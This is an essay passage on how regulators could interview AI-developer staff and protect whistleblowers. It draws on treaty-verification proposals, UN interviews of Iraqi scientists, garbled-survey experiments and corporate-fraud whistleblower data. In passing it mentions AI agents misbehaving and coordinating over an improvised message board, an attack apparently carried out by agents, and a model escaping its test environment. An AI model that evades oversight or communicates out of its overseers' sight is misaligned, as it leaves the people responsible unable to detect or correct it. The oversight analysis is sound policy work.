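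The agency also has to recognize when a report is serious. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who gets an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who sees no danger in it. This is plausible, because "the model has become very good at AI research" does not sound like an emergency to most people. They therefore propose an office for AI emergencies and a hotline with trained staff. They also suggest placing government auditors inside the companies. These auditors, modeled on the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, would attend meetings and interview staff.

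The US government had an opportunity to try part of what these proposals recommend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (September 2024) announced a draft rule that would require developers of the most powerful models to report to the bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. As LawAI pointed out, the bureau could have asked about almost anything, because its questions would not have been limited to the topics listed in the rule, but it would have put them to companies rather than to individual employees.

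Palisade Research, an AI safety group, asked the bureau to interview employees as well, once a quarter. The bureau would choose them from a roster and take people from several teams. This would improve on METR's reviews of Anthropic, for which Anthropic decided which employees to make available, although a company could still leave someone off the roster. Palisade also wanted a channel through which employees could report that their company had misled the bureau. Ideally the channel would be anonymous and the law would forbid retaliation against anyone who used it, but Palisade thought an anonymous channel would be valuable even without that protection. Companies would have to confirm that they had told staff about the channel and that no confidentiality agreement would stop anyone from using it. The research institute IAPS also asked for a voluntary route for individual staff in its *Response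 to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

Quarterly interviews may be too slow. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving nearly two months before the public learned who had attacked Hugging Face. An interviewer who came monthly would have visited at least once in that time, while one who came quarterly would have had a little better than an even chance of visiting and would then have had to pick an employee who knew about the misbehavior. Palisade seems to have seen this problem, because it also wanted companies to report within five days any sudden advance with imminent implications for national defense.

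The bureau had not finalized its rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Governments have shown some interest in what AI researchers think, but not much in questioning them about their employers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* describes a study of expert opinion, in which the institute paid the research group Epoch AI to ask researchers how the automation of AI research might go. The Intercept reported that Pentagon contracts with AI companies rely on the companies to forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, called the reasoning dubious.

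### One visit, step by step

Countries that want to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty can't assume, as a domestic regulator usually can, that a company's government is not helping it hide things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND and four co-authors, therefore designs its interviews for employees whose computers may be compromised and whose offices may have hidden cameras.

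Suppose a company has declared what code it used to train its newest model and how it divided its computing power among projects. Inspectors are due to interview an engineer who worked on the training.

Under one proposal, relevant staff would meet inspectors in person, in a building near the company's offices that the inspectors had secured themselves. Encrypted messages would not be safe enough, because an employer could film an employee's keyboard. The company would have to send staff to these interviews periodically, whether or not they had anything to report, so nobody could tell from an employee's attendance that something was wrong.

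The inspectors first check that the interviewee really is the engineer, since the company could send a loyal stand-in. They can look at the person's publications and social media, and ask questions that anyone in the job should be able to answer. They can also compare the number of people the company has put forward with the usual number for that kind of work. Sending impostors is risky for the company because each one is another person who could expose the deception.

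Next, the engineer sits at a computer that holds the company's declarations and reads those about their own work. A company representative and an inspector supervise, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard. The inspector can confirm that the engineer is reading the declarations, but does not learn any secrets. The company can make sure nobody misuses the files, but it cannot see which passages the engineer stops at, which makes it harder to intimidate the engineer.

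The company might show its staff an honest declaration and give the inspectors a false one. To prevent this, the inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the hash of what the company has declared elsewhere.

The engineer can then tell an inspector privately whether the declarations match what they know. An engineer who knows that a project used twice as many chips as declared can say so without knowing what the extra chips were for or whether using them was a violation. The two sides have agreed beforehand on what the inspector may ask, and the engineer may disclose only very little information. If the inspector tries to learn trade secrets, the engineer can tell the company.

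Finally, the engineer's visit lasts as long as everyone else's. If a visit normally took ten minutes and one person stayed for an hour, the company would know whom to suspect. Every visit therefore has to be long enough for someone with a lot to say, which wastes the time of everyone with nothing to report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests ways to make people more willing to talk, including training, financial rewards and asylum. Rewards could tempt people to invent violations, so the paper proposes paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

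### Secrets, coaching and loyalty

The agreed list of questions protects trade secrets, but it limits what inspectors can find. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board, and a list written beforehand would be very unlikely to include a question about that. Inspectors who can only ask whether declarations are true will catch a false one but may miss a danger that nobody thought to declare.

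Wasil and colleagues' questions are much better at finding surprises, but the answers would include the information a company guards most closely, such as what its next model can do. A domestic regulator legally bound to keep secrets can reasonably ask them anyway, but no country would let a rival's inspectors do so. The RAND paper mentions a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews, though they could also leak secrets.

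If employees can tell their company that an inspector asked improper questions, the company can also ask them what they answered. An engineer who has just reported a violation may then have to lie to a manager. Treaty partners could forbid companies to question staff about the interviews, except to hear complaints, but such a rule would be hard to enforce when a manager asks over lunch.

Companies can coach their staff beforehand without telling anyone to lie. Roger Boisjoly said Thiokol's managers and lawyers advised its engineers to answer only yes or no, which is easy to do in an interview limited to brief answers. The best defense is probably to ask each person for details the company did not think to rehearse, such as who was on shift, and compare the answers, because people who have agreed on a story may find it hard to stay consistent. The RAND paper says better lie detectors would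 help but recommends against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Some employees will protect the company even in a private interview, without any coaching. Many own shares in it, and under a treaty between rival countries, some may also think it patriotic to stay silent.

Experts disagree about how well interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that interviews and whistleblower programs are "likely to be effective" and have strong precedents. They think these methods could check claims about models, development practices and chip production. The RAND paper calls the effectiveness of interviews unclear, because it depends on how well people can lie. Both papers say most technical alternatives, such as chips that record how they are used, need years of work, whereas interviews could start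 soon. The RAND paper's caution seems better founded, because the precedents from nuclear plants mostly concern employers that were not working with a government to deceive their own regulator.

### When few people know

Interviews work best when many people know the information being hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These models are now old, and the lists exclude data-center workers and suppliers' staff.

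Suppose that a company has 1,000 relevant employees and that inspectors interview 15 of them each month, chosen at random, without interviewing anyone twice in a year. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that they reach at least one person who knows about a violation, depending on how many such people there are.

| People who know | After one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 98% |
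| 3 | 4% | 45% |

Interviews reveal a violation only if inspectors reach someone who knows about it and that person tells the truth. If 20 people know, inspectors have a 98% chance of hearing about the violation within a year when everyone answers truthfully, but only about a 30% chance when each person has a one-in-ten chance of admitting it. Inspectors would gain more by making people willing to talk than by doubling the number of interviews.

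Inspectors can improve their odds of getting evidence by choosing interviewees by job. A country that wanted to fool monitoring devices in its data centers would probably need experts in hardware security. There are few of them: one academic told the RAND researchers that the United States had 100 to 200, counting graduate students. Inspectors could approach most of the leading ones individually. A company that hides a data center also needs builders, electricians and chip suppliers, who may feel less loyalty to it than its researchers do.

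Automation is harder to deal with because, if AI agents do the programming and run the experiments, a violation may need only a few executives and the agents they direct. The RAND paper expects some people to remain as leaders, data-center staff and overseers of AI systems. It also suggests that countries could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Cheating would then require a person to remove that training, and that person would be a new witness.

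This is clever, but an executive might be able to have another AI system remove the training. After the Hugging Face attack, an inspector would also have little reason to trust an agent's account of a training run. Automation is another reason to start interviews early, while there are still plenty of staff to interview.

### The Iraqi weapons scientists

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 to look for banned weapons, they had most of the rights that these proposals call for. Security Council Resolution 1441 let them interview anyone in private, without Iraqi observers, at a place of their choosing. They could also take scientists out of the country for interviews, along with their families.

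Very few scientists accepted. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003 that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or meeting at the government's monitoring office. Three people changed their minds shortly before Blix visited Baghdad in February, and he said their interviews were informative. By March 7, the inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had agreed to speak alone, seven of them in the previous week.

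The late rush is not very reassuring. The scientists had been entitled to private interviews for months, but Iraq's government, under threat of invasion, had only recently begun to encourage them to accept. They may well have been following instructions both when they refused and when they agreed. Blix told the council that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that he intended to ask for interviews abroad. The invasion began on March 20, before any interviews abroad had taken place.

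Interviewing Iraqi scientists abroad would have solved only part of the problem. In a neutral country, a scientist could be fairly sure that Iraqi officials were not listening, but would then have to go home or live in exile. Taking a spouse and children would not have protected parents and siblings who stayed behind. A serious guarantee of safety would have had to cover many people for many years, even though the scientist might turn out to know nothing important.

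Some scientists had wanted a tape recording of their interviews. A recording can protect witnesses from being misquoted, but it also lets them prove to the government that they said nothing disloyal. The government can then demand that proof from everyone. Voters have the same problem if they can photograph their ballots, because someone who has bribed or threatened them can ask to see the picture. AI staff would be safer if none of them could take a recording home, including those who would like one.

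The refusals also misled many people about the weapons, because they took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had something to hide. President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraqi intelligence officers were posing as scientists and that officials had coached the real ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Scientists who said the weapons were gone had been telling the truth, whether or not anyone had coached them.

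With more time, interviews might have helped to show this. In February 2003, Iraq gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who it said had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. Blix thought the list was useful because Iraq had too few documents to prove what it had destroyed. Dozens of separate accounts of the same work could have been hard to fake, and the inspectors could have compared them with what was left at the sites.

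AI engineers in the United States have far less to fear than Iraqi scientists did. They can quit, hire a lawyer and find another well-paid job. But a treaty on AI might include authoritarian governments, whose engineers could be in much the same position as the Iraqis. The RAND paper suggests that inspectors could presume a violation if a country or company refuses to cooperate. Extending that presumption to individual employees would be a mistake, because they may refuse if they are afraid, do not trust the inspectors or have been told to refuse by their employer.

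With scheduled visits, the Iraqi scientists would at least not have had to accept or refuse interviews in public. If Iraq had been required to send all 38 of them to the inspectors' building for an hour each, its government would have known that everyone went, but not who had talked.

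## Experiments on how to ask

If every interview lasts equally long, a company can't tell which employees told the inspectors something important. But the inspectors still have a record of what each person said, and the company might get hold of it through a leak or a court case. Economists have tested a survey method called garbling that gives people some protection even then. The surveyor deliberately records some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the person said yes.

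### A survey of garment workers

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested garbling by phone on 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers in this industry seemed to underreport harassment when asked directly. In an earlier survey of garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it.

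The interviewers came from a university institute and called outside working hours, when the worker could talk in private. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each question they read a list of examples, and the worker said "yes" if any of them applied, without saying which.

The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to garbling, in which the system kept every "yes" and changed one in five "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand and asked two true-or-false questions to check that workers understood it.

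| Harassment by the supervisor | Asked directly | With garbling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 5.7% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 7.7% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The figures for garbling exclude the random "yes" answers. The increases come from a regression that compares workers on similar teams, so they differ a little from what simple subtraction would give.

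The large percentages are imprecise. About 400 workers got the plain direct survey, so 1.5% of them is about six people. The 2024 slides for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* give standard errors of about 2 points, so each increase could plausibly be 1 point or less, or more than 8. Garbling fairly clearly led more people to report harassment, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The researchers also tried two gentler methods. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method clearly helped on its own. The chat may have made women more willing to report sexual harassment and men less willing, possibly because all the interviewers were women. A few minutes of friendly chat is different from seeing a resident inspector every week, but a regulator shouldn't assume that weekly contact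 will get frightened people to talk.

Another problem with the comparison was that only the garbling script included assurances that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue" and that workers' answers were fully protected. Everyone had heard a promise of confidentiality when they agreed to take part, but some of the increase may still have come from the added reassurance.

A larger trial should help settle this. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, planned to survey 5,377 workers in three to five factories and give them all assurances as similar as possible. To test whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened, they also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they could check against newspaper reports. They had already repeated their main result in a community survey and a pilot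 study. The new trial's registry entry had no results when Boudreau (2026) last updated it in January.

### Why a random "yes" protects people

If a surveyor asks employees directly and their employer gets hold of the recorded answers, the employer will know that everyone who answered "yes" complained, and can punish exactly those people. Next time, anyone who wants to avoid punishment will say "no".

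Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel explained in 2018 why garbling makes this threat less useful. Some of the people recorded as saying "yes" never complained, so punishing all of them means losing or alienating workers who kept quiet. The threat also gives workers less reason to keep quiet, because someone who says "no" may be recorded as a "yes" and punished anyway.

On this theory, the rate of garbling should matter a lot. If 5.7% of workers would truly say "yes" and the system flips 20% of the "no" answers, only about 23% of the recorded "yes" answers are true. If it flips 1%, about 86% are true, so a worker can't easily deny having said "yes". The new trial compares these two rates. If 1% works as well as 20%, workers are probably not thinking about the odds. They may value having any excuse, especially if they expect that whoever reads a leaked answer won't know the rate.

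Garbling could also work less well once everyone is used to it. Managers might threaten harsher punishment to make up for the uncertainty, and workers might start accusing managers who had done nothing wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose starting with mild consequences for the accused and adding noise until people are willing to complain. The organization can then make the consequences more serious while keeping a recorded "yes" as likely to be real as before.

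An older method, randomized response, leaves the garbling to the person answering. The worker secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise tells the truth. But a frightened worker can say "no" whatever the die shows. If nobody says "yes" just because of the die, a "yes" points to a real complaint again and workers lose their protection. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in a workplace this method is no better than asking directly. In their laboratory experiments, automatic garbling did better than direct questions.

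The die does have the advantage that people can see it. With automatic garbling, they have to trust whoever runs the system, and the interviewer in Bangladesh still heard the real answer. One interviewer also didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard that person's 101 interviews. A regulator could have employees type their answers into a form so that no interviewer heard them, but it would still have to convince employees that the software garbled the answers as promised.

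### Two hundred staff and a team of ten

Suppose that a regulator surveys 200 randomly chosen staff at an AI developer. It asks whether, in the past year, a manager has discouraged them from raising a safety concern. Let p be the share who would truly say "yes" and g the fraction of "no" answers that the software flips. The share of recorded "yes" answers is then

r = p + (1 − p)g

and the regulator, which knows r and g, can work backwards to

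p = (r − g) / (1 − g).

If p is 10% and g is 20%, 20 of 200 people say "yes" and 180 say "no". The software flips about 36 of the 180 to "yes", so the regulator sees 56 "yes" answers, or 28%. The formula recovers p as (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%. Only 20 of the 56 people, or about 36%, actually said "yes". An employer that fired all 56 would lose 36 who had said "no".

The standard error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r)/200) / (1 − g), or about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 2% and 18%. A direct question would have a standard error of about 2 points if everyone answered honestly. But if frightened staff falsely answered "no", it would underestimate the share despite its smaller standard error.

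Boudreau and colleagues recovered much of the lost precision by fixing the number of random answers in advance. For the 200 staff, the software would pick exactly 40 people beforehand and record a "yes" for them whatever they said. The regulator would then be unsure only how many of those 40 would have said "yes" anyway. This reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points, which is only slightly higher than when asking directly.

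Ordinary garbling is nearly useless in a team of ten. If the true share is 10%, the standard error rises to about 18 percentage points. If the regulator sees only one "yes", the estimate is minus 12.5%. It would see three or more "yes" answers about 56% of the time if one person had a complaint, but also 32% of the time if nobody did. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 would have been much too small for this method.

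Fixing the number of random answers helps in a small team too, but it weakens the protection. If the software always records a "yes" for exactly two people out of ten, a third "yes" shows that somebody complained. A manager who saw the answers would also know this, and would have only three suspects.

Garbling is also poorly suited to secrets that few people know. If three of the 200 staff knew about a hidden training run, the random variation from ordinary garbling would hide their answers. With exactly 40 random "yes" answers, a total of 42 or 43 would suggest that somebody had said "yes", but a couple of people misreading the question could produce the same total. The regulator still wouldn't know which staff to question or what they had seen.

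Garbled surveys work best for measuring something common, such as fear of speaking up. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, for example, a garbled survey of 75 operators would have had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to show that most of them would not take a safety concern to their bosses.

A regulator can use a prevalence figure like this to decide which company or department to inspect, but not to justify punishing anyone. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that a garbled complaint might justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their work more thoroughly. Firing the manager would require further investigation.

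### When an inspection gives someone away

A regulator can expose an employee just by acting on what the employee said. Suppose only four people at a developer know about a skipped safety test, and an audit team arrives the week after one of them reports it. The company can infer that one of the four probably talked, even without seeing the report.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study how a regulator could hide whether a particular report exists by choosing some of its audits at random. The obvious method is to sometimes pick a company at random and otherwise audit the one with the most reports. They prove that this hardly works. Suppose there are five developers, and the regulator wants to guarantee that its audits improve a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most 5 percentage points. It can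 then audit the most-reported developer at most 30% of the time, compared with 20% if it ignored the reports and always chose at random.

Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each company, and the regulator audits the company with the highest noisy count. This did much better in simulations. But it needs one company to have many more reports than the others, and the protection weakens for anyone who files several reports.

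This method seems a poor fit for frontier AI, where there are few developers and perhaps few reports about each. A single report that a model had escaped its test environment could easily be lost in the noise, and the method would give it no more weight than a complaint about missing paperwork. Regulators should not leave such a warning to chance. Frequent routine visits are a simpler way to hide the reason for an audit, because the company expects inspectors anyway.

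### Waiting for a second report

Many people would report a problem if they knew that somebody else was going to. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting an employee file a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only if at least one other person makes an allegation against the same individual. The paper's main example is sexual harassment, but it also discusses corporate and public whistleblowing.

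An escrow can give a regulator a much better lead than a garbled survey can. When two complaints match, the regulator has two people to interview and can compare their accounts. But if only one person witnessed the problem, their complaint may never be matched.

The Bangladeshi survey seems to show that this would happen often. Among teams where at least one worker had been sexually harassed, only 8% had a second victim. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. The researchers conclude that rules requiring several victims to come forward could miss most cases.

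That conclusion looks too strong. The figures come from about seven workers per team, but the teams averaged about 53. If 7.7% of a 53-person team had been sexually harassed, that would be about four people. Not all of them would use an escrow, and those who did might name different supervisors, but a match would be much more likely than 8% suggests.

In AI, the harder problem may be recognizing that two reports match. If someone from each of the two OpenAI teams that saw warning signs had filed a report, the intermediary would have needed enough technical knowledge to see that the message board and the later alert might be connected. No regulator would have read the first report for about a month. An escrow for AI staff would need an exception for urgent dangers, and employees would have to know about that exception before filing.

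There is also a theoretical objection to the two-person rule. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models trials in which a court combines several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offense. When the punishment is severe, offenders act in ways that make it less likely that two witnesses both have something to report. Someone who has seen an offense then has less reason to expect support from anyone else, and in the model the accusations give the court almost no information. Although an escrow differs from a trial, a company that knew about the two-person rule could similarly keep each problem inside a very small team.

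### Helping people remember

An engineer who is willing to talk may still have forgotten most of what happened. Psychologists developed the cognitive interview to help witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and describe everything, including details that seem trivial, and does not interrupt. The witness may then recount the events in a different order.

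An interviewer questioning an on-call engineer at OpenAI might start by asking where the engineer was when the alert came in, what else was on the screen and whom the engineer messaged next. "Did you think the alert was serious?" is a worse opening question, because it invites the engineer to defend a decision before describing it.

*The cognitive interview*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that people recalled many more correct details in a cognitive interview than in a standard one. The effect size was 0.87, which means that a typical person in a cognitive interview recalled more correct details than about 81% of people in a standard one. People also recalled more incorrect details, but the effect size was much smaller, at 0.28. The share of details that were correct was nearly the same, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the standard one.

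Even at the same accuracy, a longer account contains more mistakes. Suppose an ordinary interview produces 40 details and a cognitive interview produces 60. At those accuracy rates, the first gives the regulator about 33 correct details and 7 wrong ones, and the second gives it 51 correct and 9 wrong. The longer account is better if the regulator can check the details against logs and messages, but riskier if it plans to act on any single detail the witness mentions.

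The extra mistakes may come from people lowering their standards for what to mention. Horry (2020) discusses this explanation in a meta-analysis of a written version of the interview, which witnesses complete on their own. If this explanation is right, an interviewer should ask how sure the witness is of each important detail, and whether they saw it themselves or heard about it later. One Cruise employee's text message about a colleague's remark turned out to be hearsay when investigators asked whether the employee had firsthand knowledge.

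The written version could be very useful after an incident, because a regulator could send it to 30 people on the same day, before they had compared memories or left the company. If a regulator had sent it to Cruise's remote operators before the layoffs, it might have captured what they knew. But regulators would still need to talk to people who write badly or hate writing, like the booster workers Feynman met.

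One interview may not be enough. In experiments with repeated cognitive interviews, people recalled new details the second time with little loss of overall accuracy, and they gave as many correct details to a new interviewer as to the original one. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat a new detail in a second interview as a sign that the witness was lying in the first.

The method helps people retrieve what they remember, but it doesn't make an unwilling person honest. An engineer who has decided to protect the company can describe the room in detail and leave out the alert. Laboratory studies also typically test memory of a film or a staged event, so they are weaker evidence that the method would help an engineer recall a technical decision from six months ago.

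The cognitive interview comes closest of these methods to producing usable testimony, because the regulator gets a detailed account from a known person and can check it against other evidence. But those details can also identify the person to others. A garbled "yes" is less revealing because anyone on the staff could have given it.

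## Corporate fraud: who reports it and what happens to them

Evidence about retaliation has to come from people who reported real employers, because researchers can't fire volunteers in an experiment to test whether they would still report misconduct. Finance has the most of this evidence, because a fraud at a large company produces lawsuits, fines and hundreds of news stories.

### Who exposed 216 frauds

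*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studies 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom, drawn from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. The sample includes only American companies with at least $750 million in assets. It excludes suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with a few special types. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of these "frauds" may have been gross negligence or even mistakes.

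For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem. The company's own managers or board did so in 64 cases. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit if the share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13% |
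| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Others | 17 | 11% |

Employees exposed 26 frauds, more than any other group and more than twice as many as the SEC. The true figure may be higher, because the study credits a journalist whenever the article names no other source, and insiders may have secretly tipped off some of those journalists. But the study counts executives as employees, including a chief executive and a chief financial officer, so lower-level staff exposed fewer than 26.

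Dyck and colleagues think few frauds could happen without several employees knowing. If so, most of these companies had employees who knew about the fraud but did not expose it before someone else did.

### What happened to the people who were named

The study looks in detail at 27 cases of employee whistleblowing (one more than in its main count). In ten, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. That is higher than the 57–67% that Beri and Baker found among famous whistleblowers.

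The 82% represents 14 of 17 cases, and three of those 14 involve one man, Donald McLendon. The 14 also include Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president who was sentenced to 27 months for the fraud, and Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, who made it disclose its fraud, left, and was running another company within a year. Counting McLendon once and leaving out Smith and Vogel lowers the figure only to 77% (10 of 13).

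In five of the 17 cases, the whistleblower sued for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the company had fired these people for complaining internally, which would be retaliation, or whether they had gone public to get revenge for being fired.

Some whistleblowers fared badly. Jim Alderson, who reported the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone nuclear plant. He made the cover of Time magazine, but his co-workers shunned him, and he said he wouldn't come forward if he had it to do over again.

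Outsiders who depend on the company for business can suffer too. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterward, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. AI developers could also drop outside reviewers they hire if those reviewers expose a problem.

### Retaliation complaints at the Department of Labor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, lets an employee of a listed company who is fired for reporting fraud complain to the Department of Labor. The deadline is the same as for a nuclear worker, and the remedies are similar. The department's workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates, and either side can then ask for a hearing before a judge in the department. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI whistleblowers complain to the same department.

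Few employees who file retaliation complaints win. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% on appeal. Across all the retaliation laws it enforces, OSHA upheld at most a few percent of complaints in the 2010s. It dismissed about half, roughly a fifth settled, and employees withdrew most of the rest.

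Strong complaints may settle, so the share upheld understates how many had merit. Still, an engineer deciding whether to talk would be unwise to count on winning. The process is also slow. OSHA is supposed to finish a Sarbanes-Oxley investigation within 60 days, but in early 2020 its whistleblower investigations took about nine months on average. An employee still waiting for a final decision after 180 days can go to federal court instead, which means paying a lawyer.

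The act did not visibly encourage employees to come forward. They exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before it passed and 13% of those that ended afterward, but the second figure is only five cases out of 38, too few to show that the act failed. Dyck and colleagues suggest that protecting someone's current job does little about ostracism or missed promotions, and doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out.

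### When losing a job costs less

If fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, they should report more when unemployment benefits are higher. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in US benefits. They counted the safety complaints that employees at each workplace made to the regulator, and found that complaints rose when benefits did. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

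An earlier summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's pay for a limited time, and no law has ever eliminated dismissals.

The main doubt about causation is that states do not raise benefits at random. A state might raise them when its economy or politics is changing in ways that also affect how much people complain. The researchers say they ruled out another explanation, that higher benefits led to more misconduct. They also found the strongest effects at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where workers had most reason to fear retaliation. That pattern is hard to explain if people were just complaining more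 about everything.

These workers were reporting workplace hazards that could injure them, so they stood to benefit directly if the hazards were fixed. Someone who reports false accounts, or a skipped test of an AI model, usually gets no such direct benefit.

### Paying people to talk

Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a much better chance of such a reward than most workers do. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the frauds in other industries.

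The 41% in this famous comparison is seven cases out of 17. McLendon, who reported the healthcare companies Columbia/HCA and Olsten, probably accounts for two or three of the seven. Smith, at HealthSouth, did not sue for a reward. The researchers checked whether regulated industries had more whistleblowers and whether healthcare companies had fewer layers of management. Neither explained the difference, though statistical adjustments can't do much with seven cases. The average reward they report, $46.7 million, comes from three payouts to two people.

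*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a better design. It examines what happened after appeals court decisions increased the financial incentives for whistleblowers under the act. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. The government tends to join cases it thinks are strong, so that share should have fallen if the money had mostly attracted opportunists. However, the decisions may also have made cases easier to win, in which case the larger rewards would explain less of the change.

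Some whistleblowers look for money even without a reward program. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares until he realized this would break insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. All he got was a small consulting contract from the lawyer. The study lists his possible benefit as "vengeance" and credits him with exposing the fraud.

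### How the SEC's program works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010 to pay for information about violations of securities law, such as lying to investors. Employees usually send tips through the SEC's website. People who want to stay anonymous can file through a lawyer, but they have to identify themselves to the SEC before it will pay them.

If the tip looks promising, the SEC investigates, and its staff may ask the whistleblower for more help. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one person who explained a complicated set of transactions, identified key witnesses and helped the staff prepare subpoenas. An AI regulator would want similar help from an engineer.

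When a case brings sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and people who think their tips contributed can apply for an award. The award must be 10–30% of the money the SEC actually collects. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The person who explained the transactions was granted an award but received no money, because the SEC had not collected any.

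The SEC does not pay for information that a person provides only after it or certain other authorities have asked them about the subject. An AI regulator that copied this rule and also held regular interviews would need to exempt those interviews. Otherwise, an employee who was asked about a problem before reporting it could no longer earn a reward for doing so.

The law forbids the SEC to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, with exceptions such as evidence it has to show a defendant in court. SEC Rule 21F-17 bans any action, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation.

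According to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024), the SEC brought a record 11 cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, about double the year before. In one sweep, seven listed companies settled over contracts that required employees to give up possible whistleblower awards. A regulator can find such a clause by reading the contract, without an employee's testimony. Whistleblowers at OpenAI invoked the same rule in 2024. The rule protects what people tell the SEC about securities law, so an engineer worried about a dangerous model would have to show some connection to what the company told investors.

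### Tips, awards and false claims

The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30. The latest figures, including those in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), are:

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | People awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | $158 million | 65 |

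Two people badly distort the tip count. They sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023, more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the total was about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024 and rose to 15,000 in 2025, so the surge in the 2024 count came entirely from them.

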